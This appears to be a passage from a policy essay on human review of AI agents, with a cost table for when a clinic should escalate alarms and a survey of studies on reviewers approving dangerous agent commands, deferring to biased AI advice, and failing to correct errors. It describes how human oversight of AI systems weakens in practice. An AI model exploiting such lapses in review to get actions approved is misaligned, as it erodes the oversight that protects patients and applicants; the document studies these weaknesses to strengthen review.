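| Losses counted | Harmful changes the nurse corrects | Loss avoided (*L*) | Escalate when *p* is above | Check alarms that are 8% right? | Check alarms that are 47% right? |
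|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's and clinic's | All | £210 | 1.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Clinic's only | All | £10 | 40% | No | Yes |
| Patient's and clinic's | One in seven | £30 | 13% | No | Yes |
| Clinic's only | One in seven | £1.43 | Never | No | No |

A more precise detector can make checking worthwhile even for a clinic that counts only its own losses, though the clinic would save only about £70 a week after paying for the nurse's time. Liability could also make checking worthwhile. With the less precise detector, the clinic would break even on the checks if it expected to pay about £38 of each patient's £200 loss.

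The rule also needs a good estimate of *p*, and an agent's own judgement may be too unstable to provide one. In *DelegationBench*, rewording the same question changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. The share of past alarms that turned out to be right would be a safer estimate. Agents may also misjudge how much a question burdens the user. *LHAW* (2026) offers a useful way to study this: it varies how burdensome an agent believes asking is and measures how much each question improves the work.

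### Do human reviewers correct the software?

The last two rows of the table assume a poor reviewer, which is realistic for at least some kinds of review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a programming agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic detector blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

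Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests, which suggests that many of them barely look. The detector would flag 45 of the 50 consequential decisions. If all 45 were harmful and the clinic's nurse were as inattentive as the testers, she would correct only about six of them.

People can also adopt an AI's biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates from similarly qualified applicants of different races. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI's advice favoured one group, they did too, up to 90% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's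 mistakes when this took extra work. A landlord who can approve eight names with one click, but has to open sixty emails to change them, will probably approve them.

Experts doing their usual work seem to defer less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of excessive deference in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their normal job. Where experts did realistic tasks, the evidence for deference was much weaker or absent. Research in courts also provides evidence against excessive deference. According to *Man and machine* (2026), the first randomised field trial of risk scores in courts, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. Other research found that automated recommendations influenced judges less over time.

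Human reviewers can override an AI often without correcting its mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet they followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, and the discriminatory AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. They also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

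This is a serious problem for the AI Act, the GDPR and Colorado's act, which all rely partly on human review. Colorado has a rule against simply defaulting to the output, but a reviewer can copy the software while sincerely believing she has exercised judgement. Approving a stream of actions beforehand is probably the weakest kind of review. An appeal should work better, because the reviewer has one case to consider and the affected person can add information, such as proof that housing benefit would cover the rent. However, few of these experiments resemble an appeal, and a person can appeal only if she knows about the decision.

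The way an agent asks also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read plans. The landlord would probably think harder about "How do you want to choose among sixty people?" than about "Send these eight invitations?" It may also help if a reviewer forms her own view before she sees the agent's choice. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment treated white and non-white candidates equally when they had no AI advice.

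Regulators could require larger deployers to test their reviewers as well as their software. The clinic group could add twenty clearly harmful postponements to the nurse's queue each month, use software to stop them from taking effect, and report how many she rejects. If she rejects only three, the group should not be able to defend its other postponements by saying a human approved them.
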